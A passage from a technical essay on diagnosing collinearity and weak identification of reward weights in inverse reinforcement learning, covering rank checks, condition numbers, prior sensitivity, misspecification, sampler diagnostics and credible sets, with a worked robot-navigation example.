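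The correlations between the *coefficients* do show the problem. The coefficients on current advertising and current promotion have a correlation of 0.98. When a single weak direction accounts for nearly all the variance of several weights, every pair of those weights has a posterior correlation close to −1 or +1, even if their features are only modestly correlated.

### Contrasts between actions

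These calculations can be badly misleading when they use a matrix of raw features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends on action values only through their differences.

EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation of a Python package, turns this into a rank condition. Suppose the analyst has already recovered the difference in immediate reward between each action a and a reference action a₀ in the same state. Under a linear reward,

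r(s, a) − r(s, a₀) = w·[φ(s, a) − φ(s, a₀)]

Stacking the left-hand sides into a vector y and the feature differences into the rows of a matrix X gives y = Xw. By the action-contrast rank theorem, y determines w uniquely if and only if X has full column rank, meaning its rank equals the number of weights.

Suppose Xw = y and Xw′ = y. Subtracting gives X(w − w′) = 0. If X has full column rank, only the zero vector solves this, so w = w′. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies Xv = 0, and then X(w + v) = Xw = y. The vectors w and w + v imply the same reward differences, so no method that relies on those differences can tell them apart.

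The EconIRL package includes a function that computes the ranks of the raw feature matrix and the contrast matrix. Its documentation gives the example of a gridworld, where an agent moves between squares. The features are some measures of distance and a penalty for each step that depends only on the state. The raw matrix has rank 3 but the contrast matrix has rank 1, because most of the variation is between states and cancels when actions in the same state are compared. The immediate reward differences therefore determine only one combination of the weights.

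The rank has to be checked before the condition number, because EconIRL's source code discards singular values that are practically zero before it computes the condition number of the contrast matrix. In the gridworld, only one singular value would remain. Since it would be both the largest and the smallest, the function would return a condition number of 1, the best possible score, even though the design leaves most of the weights unidentified.

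The theorem is about immediate rewards, but people also choose actions for their later effects. If the robot measures clearance at its current position, clearance is the same for every action available there, so its column in X is zero. But a driver who turns into an emptier hallway will have more clearance a few steps later, so that choice is evidence about the clearance weight. EconIRL therefore describes full contrast rank as sufficient but not generally necessary when actions affect future states.

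Checking X is sufficient only if the analyst has recovered the immediate reward differences, which requires an extra assumption such as a known reward for the reference action. Without one, the check can miss an unidentified weight. For example, progress towards the destination differs between actions, so its column in X is nonzero, but with fixed start and end points and no discounting, behaviour provides no evidence about its weight.

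Replacing φ(s, a) with the feature expectations μ(s, a) that follow each action corrects both errors. State-only features then contribute through the states that each action leads to, and progress drops out because its total is the same whatever the driver does next. Rolland and colleagues' test with two experts instead accounts for the future by treating the value of every state under each expert as an unknown. Their matrix has one column for each of these values and one for each feature. With |S| states and d features, the test requires a rank of 2|S| + d. If the matrix has this rank, a least-squares formula recovers the state values and the weights together, so the conditioning of this larger matrix determines how much errors in the choice probabilities affect the weights.

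A full-rank matrix can still provide very little information. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms whose profits depend on what a rival does. To separate the effects, an analyst needs to observe the firm under several different rival policies. Rival entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition, even though the three situations are almost the same. The variance in the weakest direction is roughly proportional to 1/(nσ²), where n is the sample size and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value. If σ is ten times smaller, the same precision takes a hundred times as much data.

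### Weighting the choices

The contrast matrix gives every available action the same weight, even though near-certain choices provide little information about the reward weights. For example, a driver who values clearance and dislikes travel time might face two situations equally often. In the first, a detour adds one unit of clearance and one unit of travel time, and the driver takes it on half of those occasions. In the second, one route has one more unit of clearance and takes one unit less time than the other, and the driver picks it 99% of the time.

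The contrasts (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and the variance inflation factor and condition number computed from them are both 1. But the factor p(1 − p) makes the even choice about 25 times as informative as the near-certain one. The variance inflation factor computed from the information matrix is therefore 6.8, and the condition number is 5.0 on the feature-matrix scale. The choices show that a unit of clearance is worth about a unit of time, but not how strongly the driver cares about either. If the driver picked the better route 99.99% of the time in the near-certain choice, the condition number would be 50.

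The same issue arises in generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Liao and Valliant (2025), in *Collinearity diagnostics in generalized linear models fitted with survey data*, show that the ordinary 1/(1 − R²) does not measure variance inflation accurately in these models. They instead take R² from a regression that weights each observation as the information matrix does, which is equivalent to multiplying each diagonal entry of that matrix by the matching entry of its inverse. García-García and colleagues simulated 23 combinations of outcome distribution and link function, using exactly orthogonal predictors. After weighting, the predictors stayed orthogonal only in the four combinations where the weights are constant.

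Weighting can also reduce collinearity, if the features vary separately mainly in the choices that carry the most information. The software company SAS warns that collinear predictors do not necessarily produce an ill-conditioned information matrix in these models, and that large correlations between parameter estimates can have other causes. A posterior correlation of −0.98 is therefore evidence of a ridge in the posterior, but it doesn't establish that the raw features are collinear.

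Another advantage of the information matrix is that it doesn't need a reference action. The driver in the corridor can hurry past people, slow down or crawl, with feature expectations of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2.1) respectively. With both columns scaled to unit length, the contrast matrix has a condition number of 104 if the reference action is hurrying and 42 if it is slowing down. The rank is 2 either way, but the choice of reference is arbitrary and shouldn't affect a measure of evidence. After similar scaling, the information matrix at the true weights has a condition number of 76, whichever action the analyst treats as the reference.

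### Scaling

Posterior correlations and variance inflation factors do not depend on the units of the features, but condition numbers do. If the robot's clearance has a standard deviation of 50 centimetres, recording it in centimetres without rescaling would raise the condition number of the feature matrix from 9.95 to about 251, although the demonstrations would be no less informative. García-García and colleagues found a similar effect in a data set on fractures in the roofs of coal mines. Two published analyses report a condition number of 2,093 from the untransformed data, but after scaling it is 28.6, just under the cutoff of 30.

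There are two established ways to scale a weighted matrix. In 1989 Mackinnon and Puterman proposed dividing each column of the unweighted matrix X by its length and applying the weights afterwards:

κ_MP = √(λ_max/λ_min) of X_ulᵀ W X_ul

where X_ul is X with columns of length 1 and W is the diagonal matrix of weights. They suggested a cutoff of 10. In 1991 Weissfeld and Sereika instead computed the information matrix first and then rescaled it so that every diagonal entry equals 1:

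κ_WS = √(λ_max/λ_min) of S I S, where S = diag(I)^(−1/2)

Their cutoffs, based on empirical studies, were 30 for binary logistic regression and 60 for models with ordered outcomes. None of these numbers comes from inverse reinforcement learning. The closest match is 30, because a softmax over two actions is a logistic regression on feature differences if those differences do not depend on the weights. However, this cutoff is as lenient here as it is for unweighted features.

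García-García and colleagues recommend the Weissfeld–Sereika scaling because it always gives a condition number of 1 when the weighted features are orthogonal. The Mackinnon–Puterman scaling can give a larger number, such as 1.10 in their exactly orthogonal example with four observations and weights of 1.1, 1, 1 and 2. Lesaffre and Marx argued for the Mackinnon–Puterman scaling in 1993, saying that it reflects the real loss of precision caused by the weights.

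Both scalings have merits. Suppose that one feature varies only in choices where the driver is equally likely to take either option, and another only in choices where the driver takes one option 99% of the time. The weights on these features are uncorrelated, and the Weissfeld–Sereika condition number is 1. The Mackinnon–Puterman number is 5.0, because the second weight has only 1/25 of the precision of the first once the features are scaled to equal length. The Weissfeld–Sereika scaling therefore isolates the trade-off between weights that defines a ridge, but the precision of each weight has to be checked separately. It is also easier to use, because it requires only the information matrix. Adkins and colleagues apply it to the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix, which works for almost any fitted model.

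Regression textbooks also disagree about whether to centre each predictor by subtracting its average before computing a condition number. Centring hides any near-dependency between a predictor and the intercept. In an American consumption model that Adkins and colleagues analyse, the price level has a variance inflation factor of only 2.1, but the largest condition index is 29, and the corresponding direction accounts for 97% of the variance of the price coefficient and 75% of the variance of the intercept. A softmax over actions has no intercept, because a constant added to every option cancels. The information matrix already subtracts the average over the options in each choice, so the analyst doesn't need to do any further centring.

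### A feature that hardly varies

A weight can be almost unidentified without being part of a ridge. Suppose the robot's reward has a third feature, the distance travelled on ramps. Every route in the demonstrations crosses the same short ramp at the depot, so this feature varies only through small differences in steering, with a standard deviation of 0.02 units. Ramp distance is uncorrelated with clearance and slowness.

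With 50 trajectories, the information about the ramp-distance weight is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, so under a flat prior its posterior standard deviation is 7.1, ten times that of the other two weights. Yet its posterior correlations with them are zero and its variance inflation factor is 1. After scaling, the ramp-distance column looks as informative as any other and contributes an eigenvalue of 1. If clearance and ramp distance were the only features, the scaled condition number would also be 1.

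Standardising the feature, as many analysts do before fitting, makes the problem harder to see. Dividing ramp distance by 0.02 multiplies its weight by 0.02 and reduces the posterior standard deviation to 0.14. This figure looks small because the weight is now per 0.02 units of ramp. On a new route with one extra unit of ramp, the uncertainty in the reward is still 7.1.

Adkins and colleagues call such data "short" and point out that rescaling the data doesn't help, because the coefficient changes by an offsetting amount. They use a test by Belsley that compares the size of a coefficient with its standard error. The test can detect short data, but a weight that is precisely estimated and close to zero also fails it.

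Comparing the posterior standard deviation with the prior one avoids this confusion. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation is 0.99 for ramp distance and 0.50 for clearance and slowness. For ramp distance, the prior supplies 1 unit of precision and the demonstrations only 0.02. A precisely estimated weight would have a small ratio whatever its value. The ratio doesn't depend on the feature's units as long as the analyst converts the prior along with the feature. But it requires a prior based on a real belief about how large the weight could be, so it can't be used with a flat prior.

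Liu and Lin found too little variation in data on American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarter combinations they examined, so they could rarely see how American behaves when Southwest stays out. In their main specification, the matrix had rank 42 out of 48, and some of the effects of Southwest's presence passed the rank test. But even the best measured of these effects had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the whole range of observed behaviour was 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that range would take the equivalent of about 35 times as much data.

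### Overlapping weak directions

Posterior correlations can also look harmless when a group of weights has more than one weak direction. Suppose the analyst adds gentle braking to the robot's reward, and that clearance, slowness and gentle braking have pairwise correlations of 0.98. Their correlation matrix has one large eigenvalue, 2.96, and two small ones, both 0.02. The demonstrations determine the sum of the three weights but only weakly constrain the other two directions.

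Each weight now has a variance inflation factor of 33, higher than before, but the correlation between any two weights is only −0.49. If one weight goes up, either of the other two can go down to compensate, so no pair is strongly correlated. With six such features, the pairwise correlations would weaken to −0.20 while the factors rose to 42. Checking only for correlations beyond ±0.9 would miss the problem.

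The variance-decomposition proportions can also mislead here. Because the two small eigenvalues are equal, software can return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors. One valid pair is the difference between clearance and slowness, and the contrast between gentle braking and the average of the other two. The row for the second direction would then contain 99.7% of the variance of gentle braking but only 25% of the variance of each of the others, wrongly suggesting that only gentle braking is involved. Adkins and colleagues give Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's remedy, which is to add up the proportions over all the rows with large condition indexes. Here the total is 99.7% for each of the three weights. They recommend the same when one index is far larger than another, say 500 and 50, because the larger one can mask the weights involved in the smaller.

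Shabuz and Garthwaite advocate an alternative, the cos-max method, which uses the symmetric square root of the inverse correlation matrix. The squared entries in each column add up to that feature's variance inflation factor, so the large entries show which other features are responsible for it. In their examples, they treat entries above 0.75 as large. For the robot's three features, the diagonal entries are 4.9 and the others are −2.2. These values correctly link every feature to both of the others. The method doesn't depend on which directions the software happens to return.

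### An order for the checks

The rank check comes first, because it can be done before fitting and a condition number means little without it. EconIRL's *Pre-Estimation Checks* also recommend checking that the transition probabilities are valid and that the demonstrations cover the states and actions of interest. In the package's simulated example, all 25 states appear, the three actions have nearly equal shares, the rank is 8 out of 8 and the condition number is 1.4. If people plan ahead, the analyst should check the rank of the feature-expectation contrasts. For the softmax models that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study, the analyst can compute these contrasts with all the weights set to zero.

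After fitting, the next step is to compute the information matrix at the estimated weights and compare each weight's posterior standard deviation with its prior standard deviation. This comparison comes before the collinearity diagnostics because it measures precision directly. If the ratio of posterior to prior standard deviation is small, the weight is well measured even with a variance inflation factor of 25, as would be the case for the robot after 5,000 demonstrations.

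Variance inflation factors help explain why some weights remain uncertain. A factor near 1, as for ramp distance, means that the feature varies too little in the informative choices or that there are too few demonstrations. A large factor means that the feature varies mostly together with others. The condition indexes of the information matrix, scaled to a unit diagonal, then show how many weak directions there are, and the summed variance-decomposition proportions identify the weights involved. These proportions are worth checking for any index that goes with a large variance inflation factor, even if the index is below 30.

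Posterior correlations are most useful at the end, when the analyst knows which weights to look at. If posterior samples are available, a scatterplot of two strongly correlated weights also shows whether the ridge is straight, which these formulas can't show because they describe only its local or average shape.

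## Refitting with more data, another prior or another model of behaviour

Posterior correlations, variance inflation factors and condition numbers all come from a single fit. An analyst can also change one input, refit the weights and see how much they shift. This takes more work, but it can reveal a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator behaves, which a single information matrix cannot.

### Adding demonstrations

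Suppose each of the robot's weights has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 50 demonstrations, the posterior precision is 100 along the sum of the weights and 2 along the difference. With 200 demonstrations of the same kind, it is 397 along the sum and 5 along the difference. The standard deviation along the sum falls to 0.50 of its earlier value, the largest reduction possible with four times as much data. Along the difference it falls only to 0.63, because the prior supplied half of the precision there and its contribution stays fixed as the sample grows. The standard deviation of each individual weight also falls to 0.63 of its earlier value, so the analyst can run this test without knowing the weak direction.

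If the demonstrations supplied a share d of the posterior precision before the increase, quadrupling them multiplies the posterior standard deviation by 1/√(1 + 3d). A ratio of new to old standard deviation of 0.63 corresponds to d = 0.5, and a ratio near 1 would mean that most of the precision came from the prior.

The test works only with an informative prior. Under a flat prior, the spread halves in every direction, however long the ridge is.

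If no more demonstrations are available, the analyst can refit on random halves of the existing ones. Going from 25 to 50 trajectories reduces the robot's spread along the sum to 0.71 of its former value, almost exactly 1/√2, but only to 0.87 along the difference. Several random splits are worth trying, because the few informative routes may all fall in one half.

Eisenstat, in *Multicollinearity in Applied Economics Research and the Bayesian Linear Regression*, simulated data sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations in which collinearity affected one coefficient more than the other. Both posteriors converged on the true values, but the more collinear coefficient needed more observations. With 100, its posterior had shifted towards the true value but was still about as wide as its prior. Eisenstat considers this a good use of prior information but warns that the precision then depends heavily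 on beliefs that need a convincing justification.

### Collinearity that persists as the sample grows

More data help in these examples because each new observation has the same small chance of separating the features. In *Posterior Means and Precisions of the Coefficients in Linear Models*, Pesaran and Smith (2017) study linear regression where this condition does not hold.

They start with exact collinearity. Take two identical features with true weights w₁\* and w₂\*, and independent normal priors with means m₁ and m₂ and equal precision. As the sample grows, the posterior means tend to

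w₁\* + ½(m₁ − w₁\*) − ½(m₂ − w₂\*) for the first weight, and

w₂\* − ½(m₁ − w₁\*) + ½(m₂ − w₂\*) for the second.

With true weights of 1 and 0.2 and prior means of zero, the first limit is 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the second is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6. The data determine only the sum of the weights, 1.2, and the symmetric prior splits it equally. A vaguer prior would not help, because the limits do not depend on the common precision. They are the same whether the prior standard deviation is 1 or 100. Unequal priors change the split. If the prior standard deviation for the second weight is a third of that for the first, the posterior means tend to 1.08 and 0.12, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence of a strong preference.

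The posterior precision of each weight also levels off. For two identical features, it approaches the sum of the two prior precisions. With unit priors the limit is 2, so each posterior standard deviation approaches 0.71 of its prior value, although the data cannot separate the weights. Each weight becomes more certain only because the data determine the sum and the prior restricts the other weight. A posterior standard deviation that is 0.7 of the prior one is therefore no evidence that a weight is identified.

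Pesaran and Smith then turn to features that are highly but not exactly collinear. They assume that the correlation is below 1 in any sample but approaches 1 as the sample grows, so that the total independent variation stays bounded. In this case the posterior mean doesn't settle on any fixed value. It converges to a random variable whose average depends on the prior, and the precision again levels off. What matters is a signal-to-noise ratio, which they estimate for feature j as

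λ̂ⱼ² = T σ̂ⱼ² / σ̂²

Here T is the sample size, σ̂ⱼ² is the error variance from regressing feature j on the other features, and σ̂² is the error variance of the main regression. The expression is the precision that the data alone provide about the weight. In a softmax model, the corresponding quantity is 1/(I⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, which is 1.98 for each of the robot's weights, only about twice the prior precision of 1.

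To find out whether more data would help, Pesaran and Smith recompute λ̂² as the sample expands. If a weight is strongly identified, λ̂² grows in proportion to the sample size T, so λ̂²/T stays roughly constant. Suppose the robot's next 150 demonstrations come from drivers who have all taken the same safety course, and their features have the same means and variances as before but a correlation of 0.995. Then λ² rises from 1.98 to only 3.5, whereas 200 demonstrations of the original kind would have raised it to 7.9. λ² per demonstration falls from 0.040 to 0.017. The extra trajectories still help, but much less than an analyst would expect from extrapolating from the first 50.

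Pesaran and Smith apply the diagnostic to a regression that predicts monthly American stock returns between 1872 and 2017 from the dividend yields of the two preceding months, which are nearly equal. They find that λ̂²/T fell for most of the period, except briefly after the 1929 crash, and conclude that the coefficients are probably weakly identified. But the decline is much gentler than in their theoretical case. The plotted ratio stays between 0.06 and 0.18 while the number of months grows about seventeenfold, so λ̂² must have risen at least fivefold. They also derive a formal test, but it requires the analyst to choose the value of λ² that counts as weak, and they prefer to use the ratio as a descriptive indicator.

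### Changing the prior

The idea that collinearity is a problem of sensitivity to the prior goes back to Leamer (1973), in *Multicollinearity*. On this view, a ridge matters because people with different priors will interpret the same data differently. Leamer (1991), in *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics'*, argues that two economists can legitimately draw substantially different conclusions from the same data.

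Under the normal approximation, the posterior mean is Λ⁻¹(Λ₀m + I(ŵ)ŵ), where m is the prior mean and ŵ is now the maximum-likelihood estimate. Changing m by Δ therefore moves the posterior mean by Λ⁻¹Λ₀Δ. For the robot with 50 demonstrations and a unit-normal prior, the posterior mean moves by one half of any shift in m along the difference, but by only one hundredth of a shift along the sum. These fractions are the prior's shares of the precision, so for a normal posterior this test measures the same thing as adding demonstrations, with almost no computation.

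| Prior on the two weights | Clearance | Slowness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Means 0 and 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Means 1 and 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Means 0 and 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Means 0 and 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

From the same 50 trajectories, an analyst who expects drivers to care about clearance would report that clearance matters five times as much as slowness, while one who expects them to care about slowness would report that slowness matters more. The two would still agree closely about the sum of the two weights.

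The effect of changing the prior depends on the direction of the change. Moving both prior means from 0 to 1 shifts each posterior mean by only 0.01, because the change is entirely along the sum. An analyst who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the prior hardly matters. It is safer to move one prior mean at a time, or to move them oppositely, along the weak direction.

In *Collinearity in Bayesian models*, a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader suggests that collinearity is not much of a problem with priors centred at zero, because the sampler will find some balance between the coefficients. Gelman agrees that an informative prior helps, since the data constrain a combination of the coefficients more than they constrain each one. That balance may be enough for prediction, but it is weak evidence of what the drivers value because it comes largely from the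 prior, as do the weights of 0.6 and 0.6 on the identical features.

### Changing the model of the demonstrator

The tests so far assume that the likelihood is right. Winship and Western (2016), in *Multicollinearity and Model Misspecification*, argue that collinearity makes estimates more sensitive to small errors in the model, so the usual view of it as a problem of large standard errors that more data can solve is only partly correct. They find that even a small correlation between the predictors and the error term, which the model assumes is zero, can change the coefficients a great deal.

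The same thing happens to reward weights. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights at which the model's average features match the demonstrated averages. Suppose that at the true weights, the model's averages are wrong by a small vector b. The slope of the log-likelihood there is then off by nb, and the curvature is nJ, where J is the information per demonstration. To a first approximation, the estimate moves by

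(nJ)⁻¹ nb = J⁻¹b

More demonstrations reduce the random error in the estimated reward weights but not the bias, because the number of demonstrations cancels out of the bias.

If the robot's model of the world understates average clearance by 0.014 standard deviations, the estimated weight on clearance rises by 0.35 and the weight on slowness falls by almost as much. With 50 demonstrations, each shift is about half the weight's posterior standard deviation, which is 0.71 under a flat prior. With 5,000, the standard deviation is 0.07, so each estimate is about five standard deviations from the true weight. The sample-size test would not detect this error, because the posterior would still narrow as expected.

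Wrong dynamics produce this kind of error. In the corridor from the earlier example, crawling past people has a clearance of 2 and a slowness of 2.1. Suppose the analyst knows the driver's choice probabilities perfectly but uses a simulator in which crawling has a slowness of 2.05. The equations then give weights of 0.6 on clearance and 0.6 on slowness, when the true weights are 0.9 and 0.3. If the simulator uses 1.9 instead, the weights are 1.5 and −0.3, as if the driver disliked going slowly. Both wrong models reproduce the driver's choices perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. At the junction with the side door, where the options are (2, 0) and (0, 2), replacing the second 2 with 2.05 only changes the weight on slowness from 0.30 to 0.29.

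Large weights with opposite signs on two correlated features are a reason to doubt the model, even when both are statistically significant. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, found 64 articles in one management journal that reported such pairs of coefficients and showed that these results may be false positives.

#### How large the error can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a bound on the error in the weights. If w̃ are the weights inferred with the wrong model of the demonstrator and w\* the true ones, then

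E‖w̃ − w\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL

where KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones at the true weights, and c is a lower bound on the curvature of the log-probability of each action. Hong and colleagues regard this as good news, because a better model of people guarantees a tighter bound. On a ridge, however, c is tiny. Applying the formula near the peak to whole trajectories, the robot's c is 0.02, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of 1.0 in the weights. If the smallest curvature were 1.98, the same divergence would allow an error of only 0.10. A divergence of 0.01 is hard to notice, since over 50 trajectories it amounts to an expected difference of 0.5 in the log-likelihood.

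Without an assumption about curvature, there may be no useful bound. Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the observed actions, which they think is unlikely in practice. In their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

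Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Even if the analyst knows the policy exactly, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. They also criticise the curvature condition in the earlier paper as opaque and largely unexamined. They acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may avoid some of their negative results. Assuming a linear reward with two weights is such a restriction, but it does not remove the error along the ridge, where the curvature is positive but very small.

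#### A wrong rationality parameter

A wrong value of β is less harmful than wrong dynamics, because under a flat prior it only rescales the weights. With an informative prior, it can also change their ratio. With 50 demonstrations and a unit-normal prior, the robot's posterior mean weight on clearance is 1.2 times that on slowness if the analyst assumes β = 0.5, 1.7 times if β = 1 and 2.3 times if β = 2. A larger assumed β gives the demonstrations more influence relative to the prior, which moves the estimate along the ridge. More data of the same kind would remove this distortion of the ratio, but not the error in overall scale.

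More data does not help if the drivers' consistency depends on the situation. Suppose they choose between careful and careless routes with β = 1, but with β = 0.5 on the rare occasions when they must trade clearance against slowness, perhaps because those situations are unfamiliar. An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout will recover the sum of the weights correctly but only half of their difference. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the estimates tend to 0.75 and 0.45.

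*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proposes a calibration phase in which the analyst gives people a reward function to act on and fits β to their choices. For the robot, the calibration tasks would have to include choices that require people to weigh clearance against slowness.

People may also depart from the softmax model altogether. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how the demonstrator is irrational with learners that always assume a softmax with β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, the wrong assumption reduced accuracy much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator heads for a nearby reward because the other one is too many steps away to notice. A learner that assumes a softmax concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the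 distant one.

#### Running the test

An analyst can refit with several values of β and the discount factor, with a perturbed simulator, and with both the action-level and the trajectory-level likelihood. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a range of discount factors is easy to justify. Since β and the discount factor can change the scale of the weights, the analyst should compare ratios of weights between fits. If two models fit about equally well but give different ratios, the posterior from either one alone understates the uncertainty.

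Winship and Western put a prior on the specification error, so that their intervals reflect both sampling error and doubt about the model. Their estimator performed well in a simulation where the model contained such errors. For reward weights, this would mean treating b as random. If each component of b has a standard deviation of 0.01, the robot's standard deviation along the difference cannot fall below 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, however many demonstrations there are. With 5,000 trajectories, it would be 0.51 instead of 0.10. Along the sum, the same limit is only 0.005.

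### Checking the sampler

When an analyst estimates the posterior from random draws, a ridge can also cause a purely computational error. A random-walk sampler proposes a small random step and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of posterior densities. With a flat prior and the steps of about 0.1 that the robot's ridge requires, a run of 100 draws would typically have a spread of about 0.4 in the weak direction, where the true standard deviation is 1.00. The analyst would report less than half of the real uncertainty about the difference between the weights, while the uncertainty about their sum would look correct.

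The effective sample size measures how many independent draws a run is worth:

ESS = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where N is the number of draws and ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. Steps of 0.1 along a ridge with a standard deviation of 1 give ρ₁ ≈ 0.995, and rejected proposals push it higher. If the correlation then declines geometrically, 10,000 draws are worth about 25. The analyst should compute this number for each weight and for the weak direction, because the sum of the weights and the predicted routes will have much larger effective sample sizes. It is also an estimate from the same run, so a chain that has explored only part of the ridge can overstate it.

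Running several chains from different starting points helps catch this. The usual statistic, R̂, is the square root of the ratio of the estimated total variance to the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. For several 100-draw chains that start at points spread along the robot's ridge, it would be around 2.4. The starting points need to differ in the weak direction, because chains that all start at the peak may agree long before any reaches the ends of the ridge.

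The remedy is to rescale the weights by the posterior covariance. Given a matrix L with LLᵀ = Λ⁻¹, the weights can be written as w = ŵ + Lz, where ŵ is again the posterior peak, and the sampler can draw z instead of w. In these coordinates the posterior is roughly round, and steps of around 1 work in every direction. Under a flat prior, the inverse information matrix is a suitable covariance. Estimating the covariance from a short pilot run is riskier, because the pilot run may have missed most of the ridge. An inaccurate L slows the sampler but does not change the distribution it converges to, as long as the accept-or-reject step uses the correct posterior.

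Rescaling each weight separately corrects differences in scale but isn't meant to remove strong dependence between coefficients, as Roxanas (2026) notes in *Proximal Empirical Bayes for Sparse Regression with Posterior Decision Support*. It would do nothing for the robot's two weights, which already have the same standard deviation. Several commenters in *Collinearity in Bayesian models* also recommend changing the parameterisation, and point out that gradient-based samplers cope better with ridges but still slow down. If the features are exactly collinear and the prior is flat, the ridge is infinitely long. According to one of the commenters, a good gradient-based sampler then keeps moving along the ridge until the numbers overflow, while a Gibbs sampler, which updates one weight at a time, drifts slowly and may show no obvious sign of a problem.

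The number of effective draws needed depends on the decision. Roxanas simulated 100 regressions with 500 candidate predictors and 200 observations, and used posterior draws to select predictors. Increasing the run from 4,000 to 40,000 draws raised the median effective sample size from 134 to 1,269. Average error rates changed by less than one percentage point, but in 26 of the 100 data sets the longer run led to a different set of predictors. Roxanas therefore measures how far each estimated probability is from the decision threshold, in units of its simulation error. For the robot under a flat prior, the estimated probability that clearance has the larger weight is 0.66. With 25 effective draws, its simulation error is 0.09, so another run could easily give 0.55 or 0.75.

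## What a credible set says that a single weight vector does not

The robot's fitted weights, 0.9 for clearance and 0.3 for slowness, make clearance look three times as important. Under a flat prior and the normal approximation, the same 50 demonstrations give a 95% credible interval of −0.49 to 2.29 for the clearance weight and −1.09 to 1.69 for the slowness weight. Each interval is the fitted weight plus or minus 1.96 times the posterior standard deviation of 0.71. Both intervals contain zero, so the demonstrations do not determine the sign of either weight. The 95% interval for the sum of the weights is much narrower, from 0.92 to 1.48.

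With the sum almost fixed, the posterior divides into a few distinct accounts of the drivers (percentages rounded):

| Weights | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Clearance positive, slowness negative | 34% |
| Both positive, clearance more than three times slowness | 16% |
| Both positive, clearance one to three times slowness | 16% |
| Both positive, slowness larger | 23% |
| Clearance negative, slowness positive | 10% |

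A third of the posterior probability is on weights under which the drivers prefer to go fast when clearance is held constant. The fitted weights do not show this, because a single estimate does not show the noise in a finite data set (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023, *KD-BIRL*).

### Joint and separate intervals

The two separate intervals omit the posterior correlation of −0.98. Plotted together, they form a rectangle, and in about four fifths of its area the sum of the weights falls outside the interval for the sum. The point where both weights are zero is inside the rectangle, but its likelihood is less than a trillionth of the maximum. An analyst who dropped every feature whose interval contained zero would drop both, and the reward would then not depend on how the robot passes people.

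A joint credible set avoids this. Under the normal approximation, the 95% set contains every w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w − ŵ) ≤ 5.99

where Λ is the posterior precision matrix and 5.99 is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. For the robot, this is a thin ellipse with about a quarter of the rectangle's area. It excludes the zero vector, although its ends stick out beyond the rectangle.

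Most readers will want intervals for particular combinations of weights. For a combination with coefficient vector a, the estimate is a·ŵ and the posterior standard deviation is √(aᵀΣa), where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix.

| Combination | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance + slowness | 1.20 | 0.92 to 1.48 |
| Clearance | 0.90 | −0.49 to 2.29 |
| Slowness | 0.30 | −1.09 to 1.69 |
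| Clearance − slowness | 0.60 | −2.17 to 3.37 |

A reader who had only the two separate intervals and assumed independence would calculate a standard deviation of 1.01 for both the sum and the difference. That is seven times too large for the sum and 29% too small for the difference.

Analysts should therefore report the well-determined combinations alongside the weak ones. A reader who sees only the weak ones might conclude that the robot learned nothing from the demonstrations, and a reader who sees only the sum might conclude that it learned everything it needs. With many features, the eigenvectors of the scaled information matrix help identify these combinations, but they usually mix every feature. A simpler combination close to an eigenvector is easier to interpret, and the formula applies equally well to it. Publishing Σ also lets readers compute the uncertainty for routes the analyst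 never considered. For all the intervals to hold jointly with 95% probability, the multiplier for two weights rises from 1.96 to 2.45, and the interval for the sum widens to 0.85 to 1.55.

### Ranking features by weight

People often summarise a linear reward by listing its features in order of weight. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that, under collinearity, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. They consider prediction models trained repeatedly with different random seeds, where each model assigns an importance score to every feature. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher score, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

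The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Suppose a complete ranking puts j above k. If the ranking is stable, it puts j above k for every model, including one that scores k higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

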